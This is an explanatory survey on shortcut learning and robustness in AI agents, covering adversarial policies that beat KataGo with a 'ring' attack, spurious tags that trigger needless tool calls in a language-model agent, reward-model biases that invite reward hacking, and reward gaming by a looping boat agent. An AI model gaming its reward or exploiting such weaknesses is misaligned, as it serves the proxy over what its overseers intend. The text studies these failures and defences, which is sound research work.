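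Unfamiliarity alone is a poor explanation for the victims' falls in the running game, You Shall Not Pass. Gleave and colleagues also tested an opponent that moved at random and another that did nothing. Each won less than 1% of games in sumo and You Shall Not Pass, although they won 30% to 50% in the penalty game, where a kicker can miss without any interference. Yet random movement produced activity in the victims' networks that was almost as unusual as the activity the attacker produced. As with the altered pixels, the attacker had found a particular kind of unusual input that made the victims fail.

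The attack worked much less well on four-legged sumo robots. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the attacker controlling fewer inputs, 15 joint positions instead of 24. However, the relay experiment showed that the four-legged body is also hard to tip over, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of inputs.

Training the runners further against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate in You Shall Not Pass from 87% to about 10%. When the researchers trained new attackers against the retrained runners, the new attackers won at least as often as the original had. But they won in a different way, by lying where the runner would trip over them, which suggests that the retraining had removed some of the original confusion.

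### A superhuman Go program

The simulated robots were not especially capable, so their weakness might have come from poor training. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to surround territory. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are its liberties, and a player captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is normally safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once.

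KataGo also learned by self-play. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then explores how the game might continue. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players.

The attacker could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. It started from a random network and trained against progressively stronger versions of KataGo. In its own tree search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

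The first successful attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. The researchers blocked the trick with a hand-written rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained another attacker. The new one used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training and won even when the extra rule was switched off:

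| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

The last two figures are uncertain by more than 10 percentage points because each comes from only 50 games. Search clearly helps, but the attacker still won most games at ten million visits, where a single move can take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

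In what Wang and colleagues call a cyclic attack, the attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

The attacker beats KataGo but is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs. Those amateurs would lose to KataGo, so each of the three beats one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors. Ratings based on ordinary games would not reveal KataGo's vulnerability to the attacker.

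### People can use the weakness too

One member of the research team, a Go expert, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, although a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have used the method against the Go programs ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

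The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by more conventional play in July 2026. He won two games to one with a two-stone handicap in his favour, and in the deciding game he concentrated on territory instead of aggressive fighting. He said afterwards that he could not be confident of beating it consistently with that handicap. The versions and playing conditions differ, but comparing the handicaps gives a rough idea of how much the ring attack helps. A player using it could give KataGo nine stones and still win, while the world's best player needed two stones to win by ordinary means.

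### Why self-play did not find it

Training against an opponent might seem to be a natural protection, since any weakness that loses games should be corrected. The standard measure of what remains is exploitability. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, it is the amount by which the best possible attacker beats the result that perfect play would give it:

$$\max_{\pi_\alpha} U_\alpha(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu) - U_\alpha^*$$

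Here $U_\alpha$ is the attacker's average result and $U_\alpha^*$ is its result when both sides play perfectly. Some idealised forms of self-play provably reduce exploitability to zero. In practice, KataGo trained against copies of itself, which seldom built rings or tried to capture them, so it rarely lost a game by misjudging one. An attacker trained against a fixed victim gives a lower bound on exploitability, since a better attacker might exist.

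Self-play can produce agents that are harder to exploit in small games. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, an agent that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker through a form of self-play designed to approach unexploitable play. The researchers froze Solly at successive stages of training and trained new opponents to exploit each version. In a reduced three-player game, Solly became steadily harder for these opponents to exploit as its training continued. This is encouraging, but searching for exploits is much easier in such a game than in Go, and a trained opponent's failure to find an exploit does not prove that none exists.

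### Three defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a ring attack under way. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the resulting networks and two other defences. They wanted a program that would not make blunders a person would avoid, that would take a lot of compute to attack, and that could overcome its remaining weaknesses with more search.

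The special starting positions stopped the original attacker from winning any games. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against the strongest network from December 2023. One again used a ring. Another exploited a different mistake, described below, and took only 6% as much computation to train as the victim. The developer added positions from both attacks in February 2024, but another attacker beat the network from May 2024 by creating a larger ring.

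For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained an attacker and trained KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. With modest search, each version usually beat every attacker it had trained against. The attacker from the final round still beat the final version, and so did a new one trained separately with less than 5% of its computation, at least when KataGo searched little.

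The third defence used a different network architecture. Each layer of KataGo's convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might make large rings hard to recognise. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program based on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program was as strong as top human players with enough search, but a ring attack adapted to it won most games.

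| Defence | Newly trained attacker | KataGo's or transformer's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special positions (December 2023) | Different mistake | 512 | 91% |
| Special positions (December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Special positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
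| Nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring, adapted | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks require more computation and succeed less often. *Beyond the Board* reports that the ring attacker's win rate against the December 2023 network dropped to 27% at 65,536 visits. But a defence that has stopped every known attacker may still fail against a new one. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster ways of generating varied attacks might eventually make this approach work.

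The network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Lin and colleagues, 2025) alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 recorded games by the original ring attacker, the paper's measure of the attack's success was 24%, compared with 70% for a purely convolutional network. Recorded games are a fixed attack, and earlier defences had also handled fixed attacks well, so the improvement might not hold against a newly trained attacker.

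The KataGo project released transformer networks in 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that they play more strongly and misread complicated fights less often. Better play in ordinary games is weak evidence that the new networks resist ring attacks, because KataGo was already superhuman when those attacks beat it.

### Is this shortcut learning?

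The ring weakness looks most like a shortcut. KataGo's developer, David Wu, writing on a Go forum as lightvector, in *Ars Technica article about go*, suggests that the network evaluates a group by something like moving along it in every direction and adding up the liberties and eyes along the way. This works if the group has ends, but on a large ring the process never reaches an end, so the same liberties are counted again and again.

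Suppose a ring has six liberties and the attacker's group inside has eight. In a simple race to capture, the ring loses because it runs out of liberties first. If the network counts each of the ring's liberties twice, it gets 12 and treats the ring as safe.

Wu estimates that the simple rule works on more than 99.9% of the positions in natural games. Even when the count is wrong, the group often survives, so training does little to push the network toward a harder rule that handles rings. The simple rule closely fits the definition of a shortcut. It succeeds because groups in training almost always have ends, it fails when a group forms a ring, and people easily learn a rule that works for both.

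Wu presents this explanation as a belief and an oversimplification. Wang and colleagues found some support for it in the network's internal activity. They compared two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring. The network's activity was similar up to layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed sharply. Training against the attack changed those channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did. The network therefore processes rings differently, but this does not show that it counts liberties twice. A more direct test would check whether the network evaluates a closed ring with six liberties the same way as an open group with twelve.

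How to fix the weakness depends partly on its cause. Tseng and colleagues suspected self-play, because a transformer had also failed, which made the convolutional design an unlikely cause. But Ju and colleagues trained their 19-by-19 networks on a million games between strong human players instead of self-play, and their convolutional network was still vulnerable. According to Wu, large rings are rare in professional games too. The most likely common factor is that both kinds of training data contain too few rings for the simple rule to cause many errors in training.

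In the nine-round experiment, KataGo learned to handle each kind of ring it encountered but failed when the size of the ring or the stones inside it changed, differences that hardly matter to a human player. This suggests that the problem is more than one faulty rule, because training on enough examples of rings should have replaced such a rule with a correct one. KataGo may have added a new shortcut for each attack, or its evaluation of rings may depend on many separate patterns, none of which is a general rule.

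Other attacks are harder to trace to a misleading cue. In one, KataGo gives away two stones and needs to recapture one, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. The network receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids, and giving away the stones would not have helped even if the recapture were legal. Nobody has identified a correlation in KataGo's training that would explain the move.

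A commenter on *Beyond the Board* suggests that some of these failures occur because the disaster is too many moves away for the network to detect. That would fit the separately trained ring attacker, whose win rate fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo searched eight times as much. It fits the original ring attack less well, because that attack still won most games when KataGo used ten million visits.

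The runner in You Shall Not Pass is an intermediate case. Hiding the blocker's position from the runner showed that this information caused the falls, which is stronger evidence than a drop in score alone. But the blocker's position is relevant to the runner's task, and using it improved the runner's results against normal opponents. The runner fell because it responded badly to unusual positions, and the experiment does not show that it had learned a false correlation.

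An attacker's success is also weak evidence of a shortcut because the attacker can try many strategies. Suppose only one strategy in a million beats a certain victim. An attacker that tried a million strategies at random would have a 63% chance of finding a winning one, and an attacker that learns from its results should need fewer attempts. Any agent that plays a complex game imperfectly probably has some weakness of this kind, whether or not its training contained a misleading cue.

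## Do language-model agents and robots learn shortcuts too?

Unlike the game-playing agents, a language-model agent starts from a network already trained on a vast amount of text. Developers then train it further to carry out tasks with tools such as web search. Such an agent could in principle recognise that a label at the top of a question is irrelevant to the answer. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it would come to depend on the label anyway.

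### A tag that triggers a web search

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model by current standards, to answer questions with the option of searching the web or running Python code. They used 500 factual questions, which typically benefit from a search, and 500 mathematical problems, which typically benefit from code. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. In each training run, one kind of question carried a tag that had nothing to do with whether a tool was needed. One tag looked like an entry number from a web index, another was the word "reference" in brackets, and a third was an instruction to put the final answer between special markers.

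To measure the tag's effect, they gave the trained agent each mathematical problem twice, once with the tag and once without. A web search is no use for these problems, and the problem is the same both times, so the effect of the tag is

$$\Delta = P(\text{search} \mid \text{problem with tag}) - P(\text{search} \mid \text{problem without tag})$$

The table shows how often the agents searched after training with the tag on every factual question. The training problems came from DeepMath, and GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems that the agents had not trained on.

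| Tag | DeepMath, with tag | DeepMath, without | GSM8K, with tag | GSM8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index number | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| Answer-format instruction | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| "Reference" | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |

The largest effect was 39.2 percentage points, for the web-index tag on GSM8K. Agents trained without tags changed their search rate by less than two points when one appeared, so unfamiliarity with the tags probably doesn't explain the effect. This evidence is clearer than the evidence from most of the altered Atari games.

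### How a correct answer hides the fault

With the web-index tag, the agent searched on 40% of GSM8K problems and still answered 83.0% correctly, compared with 84.4% without the tag. Because it could ignore the search results and solve the problem as usual, checking only the final answers would have revealed almost nothing wrong.

The reward has the same blind spot. If the agent searches with probability $p$, its expected reward is

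$$p\,P(\text{correct} \mid \text{search}) + (1-p)\,P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no search})$$

When the two probabilities of a correct answer are equal, the result is the same for every $p$, so training gives the agent no incentive to search less. The web-index tag is a borderline shortcut on GSM8K because the reward hardly fell when the correlation broke. Needless searches still take time and cost money, however.

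The answer-format tag hurt performance more visibly. The agent trained with it solved 81.6% of GSM8K problems with the tag present and 93.4% without it. The untrained model lost only one point when given the same instruction, so the instruction alone explains little of the drop.

Yang and colleagues also varied how reliably this tag went with factual questions. When every tagged training question was factual, the tag raised the search rate on DeepMath by 21.7 points. The effect was 12.1 points at a correlation of 90%, 11.7 at 80% and zero at 70%. The threshold seems to lie between 70% and 80%, but they trained only once at each setting, and the effect was still 2.1 points at 50%.

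The shortcut persisted even at 80%, when one in five tagged questions was a mathematical problem. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a much smaller share of levels was enough to make agents pursue the wrong goal less often. A likely reason is that an agent that misses the coin loses the whole reward, while one that searches needlessly may lose none.

The remedy was to penalize needless searches. During training, another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each tool call was necessary, and the agent lost 0.5 for each call judged unnecessary. A correct answer with one needless search therefore earned 0.5, and a correct answer with two earned nothing. After this training, the tags changed the search rate by at most 0.3 points, and accuracy on tagged problems was higher than without the penalty.

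These results cover only mathematical problems, where searching is never useful, so they do not show how often the agent still searched when a factual question required it. The penalty also depends on the judge being right and on the designer already suspecting that the tool calls are at fault.

### Does competence breed shortcuts?

In the reverse experiment, the mathematical problems carried tags that suggested programming, such as the first line of a Python script. These tags had little effect on how often the agent ran Python on factual questions. The largest difference was about five points, and agents trained without tags showed differences nearly as large.

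Yang and colleagues attribute this to what the agent had learned. Over 30 training steps, its accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on DeepMath stayed between 45% and 50%. They conclude that a shortcut forms only for a tool the agent has learned to use reliably, and warn that agents may become more susceptible to shortcuts as they improve.

They then swapped the tags. Programming tags on factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, even though the agent had learned to search well, so the meaning of a tag matters too. The agent's earlier knowledge of text seems to have helped it connect a web-index number with searching, rather than helping it ignore the tags.

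This evidence does not establish the broader claim about competence. The agent learned to use only one of its two tools well, so competence cannot be separated from the other differences between searching and programming. The evidence does not include an agent that has learned to use Python well on problems with programming tags.

A simpler explanation is that reward training strengthens whatever the agent did in its successful attempts. On factual questions, it strengthened searching, and the tag was present each time. On mathematical problems, 30 training steps barely changed the agent's results, so the agent formed no new habit that a tag could become linked to. An agent has to learn to do something before it can learn to do it for the wrong reason, but this does not mean that more capable agents are more prone to shortcuts. Yang and colleagues also used only one model, synthetic tags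 and a single random seed per run.

### When the scoring network has its own shortcuts

Yang and colleagues could reward their agent by comparing its answer with a known one, but many requests, such as those for advice, have no single correct answer. For these, developers train a second network, the reward model, to score responses, and then train the language model to get higher scores. If the reward model relies on a shortcut, the language model learns to write responses that fit the shortcut.

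A reward model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt $x$, where someone has marked one response, $y^+$, as better than the other, $y^-$. It gives each response a score $R$, and the usual training method, named after Bradley and Terry, adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible:

$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad m = R(x,y^+) - R(x,y^-)$$

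If the preferred responses in the data are usually longer, the network can increase the margin $m$ by scoring longer responses higher, which is easier than working out whether a response is right. It can also use neat formatting or a confident tone as a proxy for quality. A language model trained on these scores would learn to write long, neatly formatted and confident text whether or not it was correct, which is a form of reward hacking.

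Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, propose a way to weaken these shortcuts while the reward model is training. For each preferred response, fixed rules produce altered versions that keep the content but neutralise surface features such as formatting, wordiness or tone. The method then measures how much the margin depends on those features:

$$s = \text{average of } |m - m_{\text{altered}}| + \mu \times \text{share of versions that reverse the preference}$$

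In training, the pair receives the weight $w = \max(0.1,\ 1-s)$. Suppose the original margin is 2 and plainer formatting reduces it to 1.7. Then $s$ is 0.3 and the weight is 0.7. If the margin instead falls to −0.5, which means the model prefers the worse response, $s$ is at least 2.5 and the weight drops to the minimum of 0.1. The reward model therefore learns mainly from pairs that it can rank without relying on surface features such as formatting.

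Liu and colleagues trained a smaller and a larger reward model on a public set of preferences and tested them on RM-Bench, a collection of response pairs. On the hard pairs, where surface features are a poor guide to quality, the smaller model chose the better response only 41.3% of the time with standard training. A model that couldn't judge the content should score about 50%, the same as guessing, so a score this far below that suggests something was misleading the model. The new method raised the score to 50.0%, and accuracy on easy pairs stayed at about 91%. This removed the bias towards the wrong response, but on average the model was still no better than guessing on the hard pairs. The larger model improved from 49.8% to 54.4%.

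The timing of the measurement mattered. When Liu and colleagues calculated the weights once, before training, the smaller model scored 38.5% on the hard pairs, worse than with no remedy. At that point the model had not yet formed the preferences the test was meant to detect. Updating the weights throughout training gave the 50.0%.

The rules can remove useful content along with the surface features, and they alter only the preferred response, although the rejected one may contain misleading cues too. Liu and colleagues tested how well the reward models rank existing responses but did not train a language model against them, so it is not yet known whether the better ranking leads to better behaviour.

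### Robots that follow the camera angle

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and produce movements of a robot arm. The ones discussed here learned by imitating demonstrations rather than from reward, so their mistakes are evidence about large pretrained policies, not about reinforcement learning. The mistakes resemble the one made by the imitator that brakes when the dashboard light comes on.

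In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked three robot policies in simulation to put a spoon on a towel, a task in the training data. All three consistently picked up a can of Coke instead, a task from a different part of the data.

The policies had trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes. It combines many smaller datasets, each recorded with its own rooms, cameras and tasks. The scene therefore often indicates which dataset an image resembles, and so which task is likely. A policy can then choose a task based on the scene instead of the instruction.

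Xing and colleagues work out how strong the correlation is in a simple case. Take two datasets of equal size that have no tasks or camera views in common, and assume that within each dataset the view is independent of the task. The view then gives exactly one bit of information about the task, namely which dataset it belongs to. Dividing this by the average entropy of the tasks and the views gives

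$$\bar I = \frac{4}{C+4}$$

where $C$ is the sum of the four entropies within the datasets, in bits. If each dataset has one task and one view, $C$ is zero and $\bar I$ is 1, so the view determines the task completely. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common views, every entropy is 2 bits, $C$ is 8 and $\bar I$ falls to one third. The view still identifies the dataset, but it leaves four tasks to choose from, and only the instruction can settle which one is meant.

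They tested the idea on a real robot arm with $\pi_0$, a policy already trained on large robot datasets. In the additional training data, one object always appeared from one camera position and a second object from another. When they swapped the positions, the policy succeeded only 20% of the time and often carried out the task that belonged to the camera view. They rated its reliance on the view at 0.6, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, reduced the rating to 0 and raised success to 75%. The original two objects still appeared from only one position each, so linking the datasets through a third object was enough to improve performance on pairings the policy had never seen. When the researchers instead generated artificial images of each scene from the other camera position, success rose to 55%.

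More variety can also make the problem worse. In a simulated version, Xing and colleagues increased the camera views from two to ten but gave each task its own view. Success on the swapped pairings fell to zero because each view now identified a single task.

The data are not the only factor, however. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several policies on the same simulated demonstrations, in which each of two tasks had its own camera view. They then paired each task with the other task's view and recorded whether the robot carried out the instruction and whether it attempted the task originally paired with that view.

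| Policy | Success, familiar pairing | Success, crossed pairing | Followed the view, crossed pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| SmolVLA with an older backbone | 37% | 4% | 45% |
| $\pi_0$ | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 66% | 0% | 100% |

The backbone is the pretrained network that processes the images and text. SmolVLA never followed the view, yet it failed in 90% of the crossed episodes. Its failures seem to reflect a loss of capability, whereas $\pi_0$ skilfully attempted the wrong task. The two models would look similar if judged only by their success rates.

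Gerigk and colleagues also developed a remedy called task scrubbing. An extra classifier tries to identify the task from the image features, and training adjusts those features to make the classifier fail. Because the features keep shifting, the instruction becomes a more stable indicator of the task. With task scrubbing, $\pi_0$ stopped following the view, and its success on crossed pairings rose from 0% to 48%. On a physical two-armed robot, SmolVLA with the older backbone had followed the colour of a cup and the background in every crossed trial. After task scrubbing, it followed the instruction in every crossed trial.

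A newly trained classifier could still identify the task from the images afterwards, so the misleading information was still in the network, but the policy relied on it less. The method did not always work, since one of three $\pi_{0.5}$ runs still followed the view about 90% of the time. Gerigk and colleagues set the strength of the scrubbing by checking results on the crossed pairings, but a developer who doesn't know which cue is false couldn't run that test.

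### Does reinforcement learning generalise better than imitation?

Training with rewards might work better than imitation, which can make robots follow the wrong cue. For large pretrained models, the best-known comparison favours rewards. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning (RL) with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce written answers.

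One of their tasks was a card game in which the model combines four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in the training prompt, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test prompt. The other task was to follow a route through a city, using compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. Further tests kept the rules and changed the images. Both methods started from the same fine-tuned model and used equal amounts of computation.

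| Change in the test | Starting model | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game in text, new card values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Route in text, new direction words | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Card game with images, other suit colour | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Route with images, other cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

The second row gives the share of correct single steps. RL improved every score, though by widely varying amounts, while SFT lowered them all. In the card game with new values, RL added only 3.5 points, so most of its advantage over SFT there came from the drop that SFT caused. RL also needed some SFT first, because the original model gave rambling responses that RL could not reward. When Chu and colleagues started RL from a model that had undergone too much SFT, RL could not recover performance under the new rules.

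Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure of SFT with a similar card game and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They trained models with the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", then gave them prompts that assigned a number to each move. Success fell almost to zero. They then changed the test so that the prompt still asked for numbers but the puzzle accepted only the old words. In Sokoban, success returned to nearly the normal level. The models could still solve the puzzles but were ignoring the new instruction.

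The instruction never changed during training, which left the problem underspecified. When Lin and colleagues gave the four moves random names in every training example, the models performed much better with new names. Their success in the fake version collapsed, as it should if a model uses the prompt. Harder puzzles also required demonstrations with written reasoning. With both changes, SFT matched or exceeded RL on these tasks.

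Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, asked whether RL and SFT had received comparable amounts of data. They trained models on mathematical problems and tested them on other kinds of reasoning. RL raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem scored lower, but RL had learned from eight attempts at each problem. The researchers then increased the SFT data from about 15,000 solutions to 138,000 attempts, the same number that RL had used. About 98,000 of these attempts had wrong final answers. SFT then generalised about as well as RL, and slightly better with the best mixture of sources.

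Some of the original gap may have had little to do with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, one of the SFT models in their smaller experiment scored 1.1%. Guessing would score about 10%, so the model was probably giving answers in a format the scoring program could not parse. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) raises the related problem that many comparisons measure whether training damages abilities a model already has, rather than whether it acquires new ones.

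These results weaken the claim that imitation alone makes a model memorise, but they don't show that RL is unnecessary. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the demonstrations with written reasoning came from a model that had already trained with RL on the same tasks. In Hou and colleagues' best mixture, 90% of the data came from such a model.

Models trained with RL can generalise better to new instructions and still rely on false cues, as did the agent that searched when it saw a web-index tag. Earlier studies that Lin and colleagues review found that RL changes a model less than SFT does. That may protect the model's existing ability to follow instructions. But reward only weakly corrects confident mistakes, so RL could also be slow to remove a false cue once the model has learned it. None of these comparisons planted a false cue in the training questions, so they do not show whether RL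 or SFT would remove one sooner.

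## Why is robustness so often the stated goal of mitigation?

Penalising needless searches, or moving the coin in CoinRun, counters a false cue that the designer already suspects. The designer often doesn't know which cues an agent relies on, so research papers, safety agendas and laws tend to state the aim more broadly, as robustness. Roughly, a robust agent keeps performing well when conditions change. This definition describes the result the designer wants without specifying what might cause a failure.

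### Unfamiliar conditions, rare events and attackers

Robot controllers often train in a simulator, which never matches the world exactly. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (2020) cites this kind of mismatch as the reason to seek robust policies, since most deep reinforcement learning methods do badly when training and testing conditions differ.

A very small change to the environment can make a trained agent fail. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) trained agents to cross a lava lake by a bridge, then moved the bridge by one square. An agent loses a point for every step, gains 50 for reaching the goal and has at most 100 steps. After a million training steps, agents trained with Rainbow, an improved form of DQN, averaged −72.5 with the bridge moved. Agents trained with A2C, which adjusts the policy directly as PPO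 does, averaged −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode.

Leike and colleagues describe two kinds of policy that could handle a change in the lava's position. One looks at where the lava is and steers around it, and the other follows a fixed path that stays as far as possible from the lava in the training version. The fixed path would still work if the lava moved one square, even though the agent never checks where the lava is, so a good score after a change does not prove that the agent has learned the intended rule.

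An agent can also be fragile without relying on a false cue. In some systems a small difference $\delta_0$ between two starting states grows roughly as

$$\delta_t \approx \delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$$

where $\lambda$ is called the Lyapunov exponent. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 per step, the difference would grow about 22,000-fold in 100 steps, if nothing limited it. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found this kind of chaotic sensitivity in simulated control tasks, even in policies with good average performance. It names noisy observations and attacks as a key obstacle to using such agents in the real world, and its remedy penalises a large exponent during training. Removing a shortcut would do nothing for an agent with this fault.

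*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) warns of failures that nobody notices. A cleaning robot trained in factories might use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash an office pet with soap, without detecting its mistake. The paper therefore argues that a system in new conditions should often perform well, and should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person.

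One method they discuss, for prediction tasks, weights each training example $x$ by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$, its probability in deployment divided by its probability in training. In the earlier example of the mouse and the cheese, 1% of training mazes and 90% of deployment mazes distinguished the two goals. Each distinguishing maze would get a weight of 90 and every other maze a weight of about 0.1, so a mouse that ignored the cheese would no longer score well in training. But the designer would have to know the deployment probabilities, and if training contained no distinguishing mazes, there would be none to upweight.

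Rare events are another reason. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) point out that even a stop sign can take many forms. It may be tilted, partly hidden or printed on a shirt, and a driver should disregard one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. They also cite the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market conditions and wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes.

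An attacker can make rare faults common. If an agent fails in one situation in 10,000, and each failure loses the whole return, the failures lower its average return by only 0.01%. But someone who can create that situation at will can make the agent fail every time.

### What can be measured

Robustness is also attractive because researchers can test for it without understanding the agent. They change the environment, run the agent and record its return. They can't tell which rule the agent follows by watching it in training, because policies that follow different rules may make identical moves there. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other objectives might also explain their agents' behaviour, and they needed further experiments to distinguish "move right" from "move to the wall" in CoinRun.

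Interpretability techniques, which examine a model's internal workings, might reveal the reasons more directly, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that they have had little use in production systems. It also states that almost all state-of-the-art models undergo adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks against it. This fits the idea that developers favour what they can test, although the difference could also reflect how immature interpretability is.

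### Robustness in the safety agendas

Three influential research agendas separate robustness from the choice of goal, but each draws the line in a different place.

| Agenda | Problems with the correct goal, or robustness | Problems with the choice of goal |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | Distribution shift, safe exploration | Side effects, reward hacking |
| Leike and colleagues | Distribution shift, adversaries, self-modification, safe exploration | Side effects, reward gaming, interruptibility, an absent supervisor |
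| Hendrycks and colleagues | Rare events, adversaries | Goals that are hard to specify or optimise, proxies that break, unintended consequences |

Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may have written the wrong objective, or may have the right one but find that it takes too many resources to check often. In the third group, which includes distribution shift, the objective is correct and the system would behave correctly with "perfect beliefs", but its training data or its model is inadequate. The CoinRun agent fits this group only in part. Its reward was correct and its training levels were too uniform, but knowing exactly where the coin was might not have helped it, because it seemed to be heading for something else.

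Leike and colleagues make the division precise by giving each environment a reward function $R$, which the agent observes, and a performance function $R^*$, which is hidden from the agent and scores what the designers want. They call a problem one of robustness if $R = R^*$ and one of specification if the two differ. In one environment, for example, a boat earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow square in the right direction, while $R^*$ measures progress around the track. The agents learned to move back and forth over one arrow, which is a specification problem. The CoinRun failure would count as a robustness problem, because the designers wanted the agent to reach the coin and rewarded it for doing so.

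"AI Safety Gridworlds" argues that specification problems probably deserve higher priority, because any agent has an incentive to become more robust in order to gain more reward, but a faulty reward gives it no incentive to correct the fault. This argument applies poorly to shortcuts. The CoinRun agent lost no reward during training by ignoring the coin, and doing so became a disadvantage only after training had ended. A correct reward encourages robustness only to changes that the agent meets while it is still learning.

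Hendrycks and colleagues use robustness to mean withstanding hazards and alignment to mean steering a system towards human values. They include "competent errors" under robustness, such as when a digital assistant can book a flight but chooses the wrong destination. They also describe subgoals that come to steer a system in place of its main objective, but they put these under alignment. They cite one earlier work in both places. A skilled agent with the wrong goal therefore falls under both categories.

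Other papers differ on how to classify goal misgeneralization. The abstract of *Goal Misgeneralization* describes it as a specific form of robustness failure that can occur even when the specification is correct. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) summarises a scheme by Ortega and Maini that adds a third heading to specification and robustness: assurance, which covers understanding a system and keeping control of it. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) assumes that the proxy used for learning consists of a loss function and a data distribution. On that assumption, the CoinRun designers did choose a faulty proxy, because they always put the coin in the same place. The paper proposes reducing the whole alignment problem to generalization.

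Large international reviews now discuss robustness mainly in connection with attackers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers have made models harder to manipulate, but attempts to bypass safeguards still succeed at a high rate, and progress on worst-case robustness has been slow. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats specification as defining a system's purpose and puts defences against hidden malicious instructions under a separate heading, on building the system.

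### A legal requirement in the European Union

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act makes robustness a legal requirement for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. They must also resist attempts to exploit their vulnerabilities, including inputs designed to cause mistakes and tampering with training data.

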